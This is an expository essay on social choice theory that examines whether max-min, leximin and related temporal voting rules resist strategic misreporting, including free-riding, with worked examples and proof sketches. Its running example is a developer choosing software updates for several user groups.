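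The developer could add two boxes to the ballot, "no preference" and "none acceptable", but the nurses could tick the second as easily as they left the ballot blank. It may be better to include "keep the current model" as a candidate in every round. A group that dislikes all the proposed changes would then usually have an option it could honestly approve. This doesn't help a group that also dislikes the current model, but it makes a rule against blank ballots much easier to defend.

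### Private goods and graded scores

Yes-or-no ballots alone do not explain the problem, because leximin can resist misreporting with the same ballots when it divides private goods, where each item goes to one person. Halpern, Psomas and colleagues (2020) proved in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* that leximin is then group strategyproof, meaning that no coalition can misreport in a way that benefits all its members. Their version breaks ties by a fixed order of the people and discards items that nobody wants.

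Someone who denies wanting a necklace loses it to someone else, but the nurses can deny wanting the bug fix and still benefit from it. Being able to throw away unwanted items matters for a similar reason. Brandl, Suksompong and Teh (2026) recall in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* that no version of the rule can be strategyproof if it must hand out every item. A person can then disown an item and receive it anyway. A developer that must ship something in every round is in much the same position.

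Finer scores make misreporting harder to prevent, even for private goods. Halpern and colleagues point out that with as few as three possible values per item, the only efficient strategyproof rule is a serial dictatorship, in which one person takes everything she wants, then the next person chooses from what is left, and so on.

Psomas and Verma (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, asked whether egalitarian division could meet the weaker NOM standard. In their model, each person scores every item, and each person's scores add up to 1. They proved that any rule that maximizes the lowest total, including leximin, is obviously manipulable, whether or not it uses chance.

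Suppose two people are dividing a necklace and a ring, and one of them values the necklace at 0.7 and the ring at 0.3. If she reports this honestly and the other person wants only the necklace, the max-min rule gives her the ring, because that is the only way for both to get something. Her worst case is therefore 0.3. If she instead claims to value only the necklace, she gets it whenever the other person scores the ring above zero. If the other person also claims to want only the necklace, one of them must go without. She then gets 0.7 if the tie-break favours her, or 0.35 on average if the rule tosses a coin, so her worst case is better than 0.3 either way.

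With three people and four items, a smaller lie is enough. Suppose the first person values the items at 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, the second wants only item three, and the third scores them 0.05, 0.05, 0.9 and 0. Item three must go to the second person. The rule then does best by giving items one and two to the third person and item four to the first, so that those two people get 0.1 each. But if the first person reports 1/3 for each of the first three items and 0 for the last, she is certain to get one of those three, which raises her worst case from 0.1 to 0.3. If she got none of them, someone else would have at least two, and the rule could move one to her and increase the number of people who get something they value.

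The lie depends on her giving item four a score of 0. If she had to give it a positive score, however small, the third person might give items one and two even smaller scores, and she could end up with item four again.

Maximizing the sum of the scores, by contrast, is not obviously manipulable with three or more people, provided the rule breaks ties suitably. Psomas and Verma call this surprising, but it gives little reason to expect honest reports under that rule. A person may end up with nothing whatever she reports, so no lie can improve her worst case. An egalitarian rule gives everyone something if it can, and this helps a liar because the rule relies on her own report to determine what counts as something for her.

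These results concern private goods, but a developer's updates affect everyone. Conitzer and colleagues show that dividing goods is a special case of making shared decisions. Each item becomes a decision with one option per person, and each option has value only to the person who would receive the item. Any failure of strategyproofness on goods is therefore also a failure on shared decisions, because a single set of reports in which someone gains by misreporting is enough to show that a rule is not strategyproof.

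A failure of NOM doesn't carry over so easily from private goods to shared updates. It depends on the worst case over everything that others might report, and the set of possible reports is much larger when one option may please several people at once. A lie that guarantees 0.3 with private goods might guarantee less with shared updates, so someone has to work out the worst cases again.

The four-item lie survives this check under leximin. If the items are four rounds and the people are three groups, the developer needs at most two rounds to give the other two groups something, which leaves at least one of the first three rounds free for the liar. But she gives 0 to every option in round four, which is the scoring version of a blank ballot, so the example doesn't show what happens if every group must give a positive score to at least one option in every round. Elkind and colleagues leave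 open whether their positive results extend to scores.

### When groups report harms

A developer might prefer to ask which updates a group objects to, particularly if most people are indifferent to most changes. *Strategic Manipulation in Temporal Voting with Undesirable Candidates (Student Abstract)* (Neoh and Teh, 2025) studied this kind of ballot, and *Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores* (Elkind, Neoh and Teh, 2025) developed the results further. Their examples are festivals and fireworks displays that benefit a city but annoy people who live nearby. A group's harm is the number of rounds won by an option it objects to.

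The results for objections follow the same pattern as those for approvals. Choosing the option with the fewest objections in each round is strategyproof, but minimizing the greatest harm to any group is not, even if the rule is randomized, because a group can gain by objecting to options it doesn't mind.

For exact rules, this is the same problem in different words. If a group accepts everything it doesn't object to, then over $\ell$ rounds its harm is

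$$h_i(o) = \ell - u_i(o),$$

and making the greatest harm as small as possible is the same as making the lowest satisfaction as large as possible. The bug-fix example therefore works as before. In round one everyone really objects to b and c, but the nurses claim to object only to a. The developer ships a anyway, then ships b to make up for it, and the nurses suffer no harm at all. (The example printed in *Not in My Backyard!* has a misprint in its second round, but this version works.)

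The meaning of a blank does change. On this ballot it means "no objection", which is the same as full approval, so it is no use to a group that wants to look badly off. The ballot to worry about is one that objects to every candidate, because it corresponds to the blank that guaranteed the nurses 2. Elkind and colleagues leave the study of weaker forms of strategyproofness to future work in the case of harms, but the equation also extends the 2024 theorem to groups that never object to every candidate.

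According to both papers, results about approvals don't automatically apply to objections. This matters when the developer settles for an approximate solution. Suppose the best plan satisfies every group in 95 of 100 rounds, and the developer finds one that satisfies every group in 50. The developer's plan gives each group about half as many satisfying rounds as the best plan, but ten times as many harms (50 instead of 5).

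Choosing the option with the fewest objections is no longer safe from misreporting when groups act together. In an example with five groups, two options and three rounds, groups 1, 2 and 3 each object to the first option in a different round, while groups 4 and 5 always object to the second. The first option wins every round with one objection against two, and groups 1, 2 and 3 suffer one harm each. If all three claim to object to it in every round, the second option wins each time with two objections against three, and they suffer none. Elkind and colleagues proved that deciding whether a coalition can benefit from misreporting in this way is NP-complete in general, even if the coalition knows all the other ballots.

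The calculation appears to be even harder for a single group facing the rule that minimizes the greatest harm. Deciding whether any lie would help the group is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than any problem in NP. One reason for the difficulty is that predicting the result of a given lie is already a hard problem.

This is weak protection for a developer whose series is short enough for a computer to check every possibility. The nurses don't even need to search for the bug-fix lie, since they only have to object to the one update that everybody else is sure to want.

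## Complete ballots and the proof that max-min selection is not obviously manipulable

A group can gain under every max-min rule by hiding approvals, and if blank ballots are allowed, it can do so without knowing anything about the other reports. Requiring complete ballots can solve the second problem. *Temporal Elections* proves in Theorem 4.4 that the priority max-min rule is not obviously manipulable (NOM) if every group approves at least one candidate in every round. This requirement covers false ballots as well as honest ones, and every report the other groups might make.

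Suppose the teachers are group 1, the nurses group 2 and the programmers group 3, with three candidates in each of four rounds. The nurses accept exactly one candidate in each round. If they are honest, they are sure to get at least one update they like, because the developer has enough rounds to give one to each group. They might get only one, since the three groups could want different candidates in every round, and the remaining round would then go to the teachers. At best, the nurses get an update they like in all four rounds. According to the theorem, none of their 2,401 possible reports guarantees them two.

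### The best case is already perfect

If the other groups submit the same ballots as an honest group, the developer can satisfy everyone in every round, and any max-min rule will do so. In its best case, the honest group is therefore satisfied in all $\ell$ rounds, and no lie can improve on that.

The best-case condition is easy to satisfy, and all the difficulty in the proof is in the worst case. Any rule that picks an update everybody accepts whenever there is one, including majority rule, satisfies the best-case condition.

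To deal with the worst case, Elkind and colleagues turn the honest ballots into the false ones by changing one approval at a time. They first add every approval the liar will fake, then remove every true approval the liar will leave out. This order keeps every intermediate ballot complete. If a group accepts only a but wants to claim that it accepts only b, removing a first would leave its ballot blank until b was added.

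### Adding false approvals never helps

With the other groups' ballots fixed, let $o$ be the sequence of updates that the developer chooses when group $i$ is honest, and $o'$ the one it chooses when group $i$ pads its ballots with false approvals. The claim is that $u_i(o) \ge u_i(o')$, where $u_i$ is group $i$'s true satisfaction.

Let $\eta$ be the lowest recorded satisfaction of any group under $o'$, counted on the padded ballots. There are two cases.

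Suppose first that $u_i(o') \le \eta$. Every other group gets at least $\eta$ from $o'$, so on honest ballots the lowest satisfaction under $o'$ would be $u_i(o')$. The developer maximizes the lowest satisfaction, so $o$ must give every group, including group $i$, at least $u_i(o')$.

Now suppose that $u_i(o') > \eta$. Then some other group is worst off under $o'$, and removing the padding leaves the lowest satisfaction at $\eta$. The sequence $o$ must do at least as well on honest ballots. It can't do better. Padding never lowers anyone's recorded satisfaction, so if $o$ did better on honest ballots, it would also do better on the padded ballots, and the developer would not have chosen $o'$. The two sequences therefore tie at $\eta$ on both sets of ballots, and the developer uses the numbering of the groups to break the tie.

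The groups numbered before $i$ submit the same ballots either way. If $o$ and $o'$ satisfied any of those groups differently, the tie-break would favour the same sequence both times. But the developer chose $o$ once and $o'$ once, so those groups do equally well under both. The tie-break then compares group $i$'s own satisfaction, and the developer chose $o$ on honest ballots, so $u_i(o) \ge u_i(o')$.

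This result is stronger than NOM requires. It holds for each set of other ballots separately, so a group that knows what everyone else will report still can't gain by over-approving. It also doesn't depend on complete ballots, so every profitable lie under the priority max-min rule must leave out some update that the group really accepts.

### Removing true approvals can pay

An example with four groups and two rounds shows that no such result is possible for removals. The candidates in each round are a and b.

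| | Accepts in round one | Accepts in round two |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | a, b | a |
| Group 2 | b | b |
| Group 3 | a | b |
| Group 4 | b | a |

If everyone is honest, the developer has to ship b twice, because each of the other three sequences leaves some group with nothing. Group 1 gets one update it accepts and group 2 gets two.

Suppose group 1 leaves b out of its first ballot. According to the ballots, shipping b twice now gives group 1 nothing, so every sequence leaves at least one group at 0. The max-min requirement therefore excludes no sequence, and the priority rule, which serves group 1 first and group 2 next, ships a twice. Group 1 gets two updates it accepts, and group 2 drops from two to none.

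This is worse than the bug-fix lie, which only changed who got the extra update. Here the lie removes the guarantee that everyone gets something, and the liar benefits because it is group 1.

The lie is still not an obvious manipulation. Group 1 accepts either candidate in round one, so its true satisfaction is 1 or 2 whatever it reports. Honesty can give it 1, as it does here. The lie can also give it 1, for example if the other three groups swap a and b in their first-round ballots. Group 2 then accepts a in round one and b in round two, group 3 accepts b in both rounds, and group 4 accepts a in both. If group 1 still lies, the only sequence that gives every group at least one candidate it reports accepting is a followed by b, and group 1's true satisfaction is 1.

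With other ballots, the lie lowers group 1's satisfaction. Suppose group 2 accepts either candidate in round one and only b in round two, while groups 3 and 4 accept only b in both rounds. If group 1 reports honestly, the rule selects b and then a, which gives group 1 a satisfaction of 2. If group 1 leaves out b in round one, two sequences tie with one success each for group 1 on the reported ballots, and the rule breaks the tie by group 2's satisfaction. Group 2 does better with a followed by b, so the rule selects that sequence and group 1 gets a satisfaction of 1.

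### Swapping two candidates

The same swap proves the general case. Suppose group $i$'s ballot for some round includes both $p$ and $p'$, and the group then drops $p$, which it really accepts. Take a set of ballots from the others that led to a bad result for the group before it dropped $p$. We want to find a set that leads to a result at least as bad afterwards.

If the developer would not have shipped $p$ in that round, the same ballots work. The chosen sequence scores the same as before, and no other sequence scores higher than it did, because dropping an approval cannot raise a recorded satisfaction.

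If the developer would have shipped $p$, we swap the other groups' approvals for $p$ and $p'$ in that round, so those that approved $p$ now approve $p'$ and vice versa. Group $i$ still approves $p'$, so $p'$ now has exactly the support that $p$ had. The old sequence with $p'$ in place of $p$ therefore looks as good as the old sequence did before the swap.

No rival sequence has overtaken it. Each rival has a counterpart in the old situation, with $p$ and $p'$ swapped. The other groups are equally satisfied by a rival and its counterpart. Group $i$ looks equally satisfied too, unless the rival uses $p$. Then group $i$ looks less satisfied, because it no longer approves $p$. So no rival looks better than its counterpart did, and no counterpart beat the old choice.

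So the developer can ship $p'$ where it would have shipped $p$. Group $i$ really accepts $p$ but may not really accept $p'$, which it could have falsely approved earlier. Either way, it is no better off than with $p$.

The proof repeats this step for each approval that the liar drops. It starts from the ballots that are worst for the honest group and ends with ballots against which the complete lie does no better than honesty did against the starting ballots. The lie's worst case is therefore no better than honesty's worst case, which completes the proof.

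The version in *Temporal Elections* has two small gaps at this point, both of which can be closed. When Elkind and colleagues match a rival with its counterpart, they replace $p'$ with $p$, but they also need to replace $p$ with $p'$. Otherwise, the other groups' satisfaction may not match if the rival uses $p$.

The other gap concerns ties. Two sequences can give every group the same recorded satisfaction but differ in how much they actually satisfy the liar. For instance, both might credit the liar with one success, but one sequence does so for an update the liar likes and the other for an update it only pretended to like. So it isn't enough to show that one of the tied sequences is bad for the liar, since the developer might choose another.

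The repair is to show that, at every stage, no sequence tied for first place gives the liar more than the honest worst case. This holds after the additions because the padding argument applies to any sequence that ties for first place on the padded ballots. It still holds after a removal because every sequence that then ties for first place has a counterpart that tied for first place before the removal and was at least as good for the liar.

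### Where the proof needs complete ballots

Only the swap requires complete ballots. When a group drops $p$, the proof needs another candidate $p'$ that the group still approves in that round, so that the others can shift their support to it.

The blank-ballot lie violates this condition. The nurses in that example really accept both a and b in round one. If they drop only a, the proof can swap a with b, but if they also drop b, the ballot is blank and there is nothing left to swap b with.

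### When somebody must get nothing

The four-group example depends on the lowest possible satisfaction falling to 0. Complete ballots rule this out if there are at least as many rounds as groups, since each group can then be satisfied in a different round, though far fewer rounds are often enough.

Elkind and colleagues use a halving argument for two candidates. In the first round, at least one of the two has the approval of half the groups or more, so the developer ships that one and sets those groups aside. It does the same with the remaining groups in the next round, and continues until none are left. For 100 groups this takes seven rounds. (Their general formula, $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds for $n$ groups, is one round short when $n$ is a power of two. Two groups that want opposite things clearly need two rounds.)

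The argument extends to three candidates, where each round satisfies at least a third of the remaining groups. Eleven rounds are then enough for 100 groups, and four are enough for up to seven. A developer with three associations and four updates a year is within that limit. One that asks 100 groups about four updates may well find that at least one group must get nothing. The priority rule then works down its list.

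### A theorem about one tie-break

The theorem covers only one max-min rule. Max-min rules that break ties differently can be obviously manipulable, even with complete ballots.

Suppose two groups vote once on a, b and c. The developer ships a candidate both groups accept if there is one. Otherwise, it favours group 1 if group 1's ballot names exactly one candidate, and group 2 if not, perhaps because it assumes that a group with only one acceptable option needs that option more. This is a max-min rule. Group 1 really accepts a and b. If it says so and group 2 accepts only c, the developer ships c. If group 1 instead claims to accept only a, the developer ships a whether or not group 2 accepts it, so the lie raises group 1's worst case from 0 to 1.

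The theorem also does not make the priority rule strategyproof, because the bug-fix lie works with complete ballots too. The proof leaves room for this because, for removals, it compares the outcome of lying against one set of the others' ballots with the outcome of honesty against a different set. That is valid for comparing worst cases, but it does not show how lying and honesty compare when the others' ballots are fixed. Borodin and Lueger note that nobody has yet fully characterized which temporal voting rules are strategyproof.

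Summaries of the result are often imprecise about its limits. The introduction to the conference version by Elkind and colleagues mentions leximin in the same misleading way as the full version, although both abstracts correctly describe the tie-breaking as lexicographic. Their conclusion is also accurate, since it claims only that a NOM rule exists. Borodin and Lueger instead understate the result. They report that every deterministic rule that maximizes the lowest satisfaction fails even a relaxation of strategyproofness, and they don't mention the exception for complete ballots, although they assume complete ballots throughout their paper.

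### Over-approving under leximin

The difference between the two rules matters for the proof, because under leximin a false approval can help. Suppose six groups vote in two rounds. Round one offers $x$ and $x'$, and round two offers $y$, $y'$ and $w$. Each group accepts one candidate per round:

- Group 1 accepts $x'$ and $w$.
- Group 2 accepts $x$ and $y$.
- Groups 3 and 4 accept $x'$ and $y$.
- Groups 5 and 6 accept $x$ and $y'$.

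The table gives each group's true satisfaction under the six possible sequences. The last two columns list the recorded satisfactions from lowest to highest, first when everyone is honest and then when group 1 falsely adds $y'$ to its second ballot.

| Updates chosen | Group 1 | Group 2 | Groups 3, 4 (each) | Groups 5, 6 (each) | All honest | Group 1 adds $y'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x, y$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 |
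| $x, y'$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| $x, w$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| $x', y$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| $x', y'$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| $x', w$ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 |

When everyone is honest, leximin chooses $x$ and $y$, which leaves group 1 with nothing. The closest alternative is $x'$ and $y'$, which leaves group 2 with nothing. The two pairs tie until the last place in the list, where $x'$ and $y'$ have a 1 and $x$ and $y$ have a 2.

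If group 1 pretends to accept $y'$, its recorded satisfaction under $x'$ and $y'$ rises from 1 to 2, which makes the two lists identical. If ties go to the lower-numbered group, the developer ships $x'$ and $y'$, and group 1's true satisfaction is 1 instead of 0.

A group can gain under an egalitarian rule by exaggerating how satisfied it would be. At least one group gets nothing under either sequence, so the leximin choice depends on the groups that are better off. Group 1 makes its preferred sequence look better by pretending to be one of them.

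The proof that padding never helps therefore fails for leximin. Under the priority rule, an honest group 1 already gets as much as any max-min sequence can give it, so padding cannot get it more. On the honest ballots in this example, the priority rule would ship $x'$ and $w$. Group 1 would get 2, but three groups would get nothing, compared with one under leximin.

The example does not show that leximin is obviously manipulable, because the same lie can leave group 1 with nothing. Suppose the other five groups all want $x$ and then $y'$. If group 1 is honest, the developer gives every group exactly one update it wants. If group 1 claims to accept $y'$, the developer ships $x$ and $y'$ and records one success for group 1 and two for every other group, but group 1 gets nothing it actually wants. Group 1's worst case is 0 whether it lies or not.

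### Is leximin also NOM?

No published work seems to prove or refute that leximin is NOM with complete ballots. However, leximin is also NOM if ties between equal lists go to the lower-numbered group, as in the example. The argument below is not in *Temporal Elections*, but it builds on the swap.

The best case is the same as before, so only the worst case needs attention. The first kind of lie to check only withholds approvals and leaves no ballot blank. The swap works here as it does for the priority rule, because two conditions hold. Leximin ranks a sequence higher whenever some group's recorded satisfaction rises and no group's falls, and the numbering ensures that any sequences still tied at the end give each group the same recorded satisfaction. Such a lie therefore can't raise a group's worst case under leximin.

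A lie may include false approvals in some rounds. In each of those rounds, all the other groups might approve only an update that the liar has falsely approved. That update wins, because any other choice would reduce the reported successes of all the other groups without increasing the liar's. The liar actually gains nothing from those rounds. Each such round adds one reported success to every group's total, which doesn't affect comparisons between groups, so leximin selects updates in the remaining rounds as if they were the whole series. In those remaining rounds the liar only withholds approvals or reports honestly, so the lie guarantees no more than an honest group would be guaranteed in the shorter series.

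What remains is to show that extra rounds never reduce what an honest group is guaranteed. Take the ballots that are worst for the honest group in the longer series, and delete one round. Every group that accepted that round's winner loses a success, which might change what leximin chooses in the other rounds. The following adjustments to the other groups' ballots prevent this from helping the honest group:

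- If another group loses a success and the chosen sequence fails to satisfy it in some remaining round, let it approve every candidate in that round. It then gets the success back under the chosen sequence, and gets back at most one under any rival.
- If another group loses a success but the chosen sequence satisfies it in every remaining round, leave its ballots alone. No rival gives it more, and under leximin a lost success counts for at least as much against a sequence that gives the group less to begin with. The chosen sequence therefore stays ahead.
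- If the honest group itself loses a success, find a remaining round in which it dislikes the winner, and swap the others' approvals for that winner and a candidate it likes. It gets its success back when the liked candidate wins, and no rival gains more from the change. If there is no such round, the group is satisfied in every round of the shorter series, which is still one success fewer than it had in the longer one.

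In each case, some ballots for the shorter series give the honest group no more than its worst case in the longer one. Adding the deleted rounds back one at a time shows that the full series guarantees an honest group at least as much as any part of it. Since the lie guarantees the group no more than honesty would in part of the series, it can't raise the group's worst case.

In the six-group example, the lie contains a false approval only in round two. If the other five groups all approve only $y'$ in that round, group 1 can benefit only from round one, and a single round with five opponents does not guarantee it any benefit.

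The way leximin breaks ties still matters, because two sequences with the same sorted list can treat a particular group very differently, as the first and fifth rows of the table show once group 1 has lied. If the developer broke such ties by some other method, such as a fixed order of the candidates, the swap could change which of the tied sequences it picks, and the argument would no longer hold. A developer that wants both leximin's more equal results and this protection should announce a numbering of the groups in advance. The numbering matters much less under leximin than under the priority rule, because it decides only between sequences whose sorted lists are identical.

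## Withholding approval from an update that will win anyway

With complete ballots, both the priority max-min rule and leximin with numbered groups are not obviously manipulable (NOM). The nurses in the bug-fix example could still gain under either rule by opposing an update that was going to win anyway. Lackner and colleagues study this kind of lie separately.

In their definition, a group free-rides in a round if it truly accepts the update that would win under honest voting but leaves that update off its ballot, and the update still wins. A group may free-ride in several rounds, but it must vote honestly in all the others.

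Their example has three voters and two issues and works like the bug-fix case. The voters agree on the first issue, but each wants a different outcome on the second. One of them gets the outcome she wants on the second issue by opposing the option they all prefer on the first.

The definition requires only that the update win without the free-rider's support. Depending on what happens in the other rounds, she may end up better off, worse off or where she was. Lackner and colleagues also define a looser version, *generalized free-riding*, in which the lie may change the winner of the round as long as the free-rider really accepts the new winner too.

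### Which rules allow it

Lackner and colleagues examine two large families of rules, both of which include majority rule. In the first, named after the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele, a group contributes $f(1)$ points for its first approved update, $f(2)$ for its second and so on, and the developer maximizes the total. The points never increase from one approved update to the next. Equal points give majority rule, while 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on give Proportional Approval Voting.

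In the second family, the developer lists the groups' recorded satisfactions from lowest to highest, $s_1 \le s_2 \le \dots \le s_n$, and maximizes

$$\alpha_1 s_1 + \alpha_2 s_2 + \dots + \alpha_n s_n.$$

Equal weights again give majority rule, and putting all the weight on $s_1$ gives a max-min rule. Leximin over $\ell$ rounds uses the weights $1, \frac{1}{\ell n}, \frac{1}{\ell^2 n^2}$ and so on, which shrink so fast that one extra success at any place in the list outweighs all possible losses later in the list.

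Their Theorem 3 states that a group can gain by free-riding under every rule in both families except majority rule, whether the developer decides all the rounds together or one after another. (For the second family, the proof assumes that, for some number of groups, the rule gives the worst-off group more weight than the best-off. Any rule meant to help the worst-off would satisfy this.) In the abstract of the later journal version, Lackner and colleagues write that "even weak fairness considerations enable free-riding".

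Two rounds and four groups are enough for this manipulation to work under Proportional Approval Voting. Suppose all four groups accept only a in round one. In round two, groups 1 and 2 accept only b, and groups 3 and 4 accept only a. If everyone is honest, a wins round one, and round two is a tie that a fixed order of the candidates breaks in favor of a. If group 1 instead claims to accept only b in round one, a still wins that round with three supporters. But on the submitted ballots, a followed by b now scores 4.5 points, against 4 for a in both rounds, so b wins round two and group 1 gets an update it accepts in both rounds.

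Free-riding also works under some rules outside the two families. Borodin and Lueger give an example for the Method of Equal Shares, under which each group has a budget of 1 and the supporters of a winning update split its price. With three groups and four rounds, each update's price is 3/4. If all three groups honestly approve the same update in each of the first three rounds, each pays 1/4 per round. In round four, each group wants a different update but has only 1/4 left, so none can afford the one it wants.

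If group 3 instead withholds its approval in rounds two and three, the other two groups pay 3/8 each in both rounds and run out of money. (The printed table shows them with 3/16 each left, but two payments of 3/8 use up the 3/4 each had.) Group 3 still has 3/4, buys the update it wants in round four and finishes with four successes instead of three.

### Why it cannot hurt under offline leximin

When the developer uses leximin to decide all the rounds together, free-riding can raise the free-rider's true satisfaction but never lower it (Lackner and colleagues, Proposition 4).

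To see why, let $o$ be the sequence the developer chooses on honest ballots and $o'$ the one it chooses after a group free-rides in one round. Suppose $o'$ were worse for that group, giving it fewer successes than $o$. Both sequences ship the popular update in that round, so the false ballot lowers the group's recorded successes by one under each. Under leximin, a loss matters more when the group has fewer successes, so the false ballot counts more against $o'$ than against $o$. Since $o$ ranked at least as high as $o'$ on honest ballots, it now ranks strictly higher, and the developer would not have chosen $o'$. The argument holds however the developer breaks ties, and also if the group free-rides in several rounds.

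Lackner and colleagues leave open whether this extends to other rules that decide all rounds together. It does for the priority max-min rule, by an argument that is not in their paper. Suppose again that $o'$ is worse for the free-rider. The lie lowers its recorded satisfaction by the same amount under both sequences, so it is still lower under $o'$. The developer could switch to $o'$ only if the lowest satisfaction there were at least as high as under $o$, which requires some other group to be the worst off under $o$. Then the two sequences have the same lowest satisfaction, with or without the lie, and the developer has to break the tie using the numbering of the groups. The tie-break gives the same result both times, because the lie subtracts equally from the free-rider's record under each sequence. So the developer would have stayed with $o$.

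Neither argument covers generalized free-riding. In the four-group example from the previous section, group 1 accepted both a and b in round one but hid its approval of b. With one set of ballots from the other groups, this changed the winner from b to a. Group 1 then lost round two, so it ended with one update it accepted instead of two.

### What a free-rider needs to know

A rule can be NOM and still offer a lie that carries no risk, because NOM and Proposition 4 cover different sets of ballots. NOM compares worst cases over everything the other groups might report, including reports under which the popular update loses once the liar stops supporting it. Proposition 4 covers only the reports under which the update still wins. If a group withholds approval and the update loses as a result, the group hasn't free-ridden, and nothing guarantees that it won't end up worse off.

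In the bug-fix example, the nurses want a in round one and b in round two, but they claim to accept only c in round one and report round two honestly. Suppose the teachers want a both times, as before, but the programmers turn out to want c both times. If the nurses are honest, every max-min rule ships a and then c, which gives each group one success. If they lie, every max-min rule ships c and then a, because only that sequence gives each group a recorded success. The nurses then get an update they don't want in both rounds.

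Knowing that an update is popular doesn't make it safe to withhold approval either. Suppose 100 groups all accept only a in round one. In round two, 99 of them accept only a and the nurses accept only b. Honest ballots lead leximin to ship a twice, which gives the nurses one success. If the nurses claim to want only c in round one, both a then b and c then a give all 100 groups exactly one recorded success. The numbering can't break this tie, so an arbitrary order does. The nurses get either two updates they like or none, even though the other 99 groups approve a in round one.

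*It's Not All Black and White* (2025) measures this dependence on information by counting how many other reports someone must know before she can manipulate safely. The bug-fix lie is safe if the nurses know both of the other ballots, but not if they know only the teachers'. Some other lie might need less information, so this example doesn't determine leximin's score on the measure.

NOM therefore offers little protection against free-riding once a group can predict the result of a round. Its protection in practice depends on how uncertain that prediction is.

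### How free-riding backfires when rounds come in order

If the developer settles each round before moving to the next, a successful free-ride can leave the free-rider worse off. Proposition 7 of Lackner and colleagues shows this for a simple sequential max-min rule. In each round, the developer picks the update that maximizes the lowest total satisfaction among the groups so far, with ties going to update a. The table lists what each of five groups accepts, followed by the winners when everyone is honest and when group 1 claims to want b in round two.

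| Round | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Groups 4 and 5 | Winner, all honest | Winner, group 1 free-rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | b | b | a | a | a |
| 2 | a | a | a | a | a | a |
| 3 | b | a | a | b | a | b |
| 4 | b | b | c | a | b | a |
| 5 | b | a | b | b | b | a |

With honest ballots, a wins the first round by tie-break and the second because everyone accepts it. No update in round three can raise the lowest satisfaction, so a wins again. Group 1 alone now has the lowest satisfaction, 1, so the developer ships b in round four to help it. Four groups then have a satisfaction of 2 and one has 3, and shipping b again in round five brings everyone to 3.

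When group 1 free-rides, a still wins round two, but group 1's recorded satisfaction is now 0. The developer helps it immediately by shipping b in round three, which leaves groups 1, 2 and 3 tied for the lowest recorded satisfaction, at 1. No single update in round four or five satisfies all the groups tied for lowest, so the minimum stays at 1 whichever update ships, and a wins both rounds by tie-break. Group 1 ends with a true satisfaction of 2 instead of 3.

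Group 1 got the extra attention it lied for, but one round early, when it gained one success and lost the position that would have brought it two more. Honest ballots gave all five groups three successes each, while the lie left group 3 with one and groups 4 and 5 with four each.

This rule is cruder than sequential leximin, which would choose b in round one because it has more supporters. But free-riding can backfire under sequential leximin too. Lackner and colleagues construct an example with four rounds and eight or more groups in which the free-rider again drops from 3 to 2. They also show that free-riding can backfire under every sequential rule in the Thiele family except majority rule.

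### Two free-riders at once

So far only one group has lied, but in the bug-fix example the nurses and the programmers have the same reason to withhold approval from a in round one, since each expects to finish with 1 while the teachers get 2. Suppose both claim to accept only c. Then a, which all three groups want, has only one recorded supporter. The only sequence that appears to give every group something is c followed by a, so every max-min rule chooses it. The bug remains, the nurses and the programmers get nothing, and the teachers get one update instead of two.

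The next table gives the true satisfaction of the nurses, then that of the programmers. It assumes that the teachers are honest and that they win the tie in round two if everyone else is honest too.

| | Programmers honest | Programmers withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses honest | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Nurses withhold | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

This situation is closer to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, than to the usual free-rider problem. A group does better by withholding only if the other group is honest. The nurses should approve the fix if they expect the programmers to withhold. In the free-rider problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes it, each person can reason that she is better off not contributing whether or not the others contribute, and everyone may end up worse off.

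If each group withholds with probability 1/2, neither can do better on average by changing its behaviour. Both then average 1, the same as if both were honest, but the fix everyone wanted fails a quarter of the time.

The result also depends on which update each group falsely names. If the nurses name b in round one and the programmers name c, the ballots show no agreement among the three groups. Leximin can then give only two of them a recorded success, and whether the fix ships depends on the tie-breaking rule.

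A single free-rider can harm a group that shares her views, because the developer no longer sees that its members agree. Borodin and Lueger study this for rules that guarantee representation to sets of like-minded voters. Their weakest guarantee is that in any large enough set, at least one member approves at least one winner. This still holds with one strategic voter, since she lies only if it gains her at least one winner she approves, and that is enough to satisfy the guarantee for her set. A stronger guarantee gives each set a number of winners in proportion to its size and how often its members agree. They show that under this guarantee, the loss from one strategic voter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

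### How hard it is to find a profitable free-ride

Lackner and colleagues also study how much computation a free-rider would need. When a rule decides all rounds together, even determining whether a given update will win a given round is NP-hard. This holds for every rule in the Thiele family except majority rule, and for all the rules in the second family that favour the worst-off.

A group might already know the winner, for instance because support is overwhelming or a polling agency has published a projection. It would then only need to determine whether the update would still win without its approval. Determining this is also NP-hard for leximin, and it is coNP-hard, which is similarly difficult, for a bare max-min rule.

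Sequential rules have no such barrier, because the developer, or anyone else with the ballots, can compute each winner quickly. But it is hard to work out whether free-riding will help in the end. For sequential Proportional Approval Voting and the sequential max-min rule, deciding whether any free-riding plan would benefit a group is NP-complete. Lackner and colleagues prove the same for generalized free-riding under sequential leximin.

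The proof for the sequential max-min rule shows where the difficulty comes from. It divides most of the series into blocks of four rounds, and the liar can free-ride only in the first round of each block. The liar wins three rounds in the block whatever it does, but whether it free-rides determines which of two other groups falls behind. It wins the last round of the series only if its pattern of choices solves a logical puzzle. Each extra block doubles the number of patterns, so ten blocks allow 1,024.

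Lackner and colleagues note that these hardness results are not "an unbreakable defense against manipulation", since modern solvers often handle NP-complete problems well. They argue that free-riding appeals to people because it is simple, and that someone able to solve hard problems has no reason to stick to it when they could search for the best lie of any kind.

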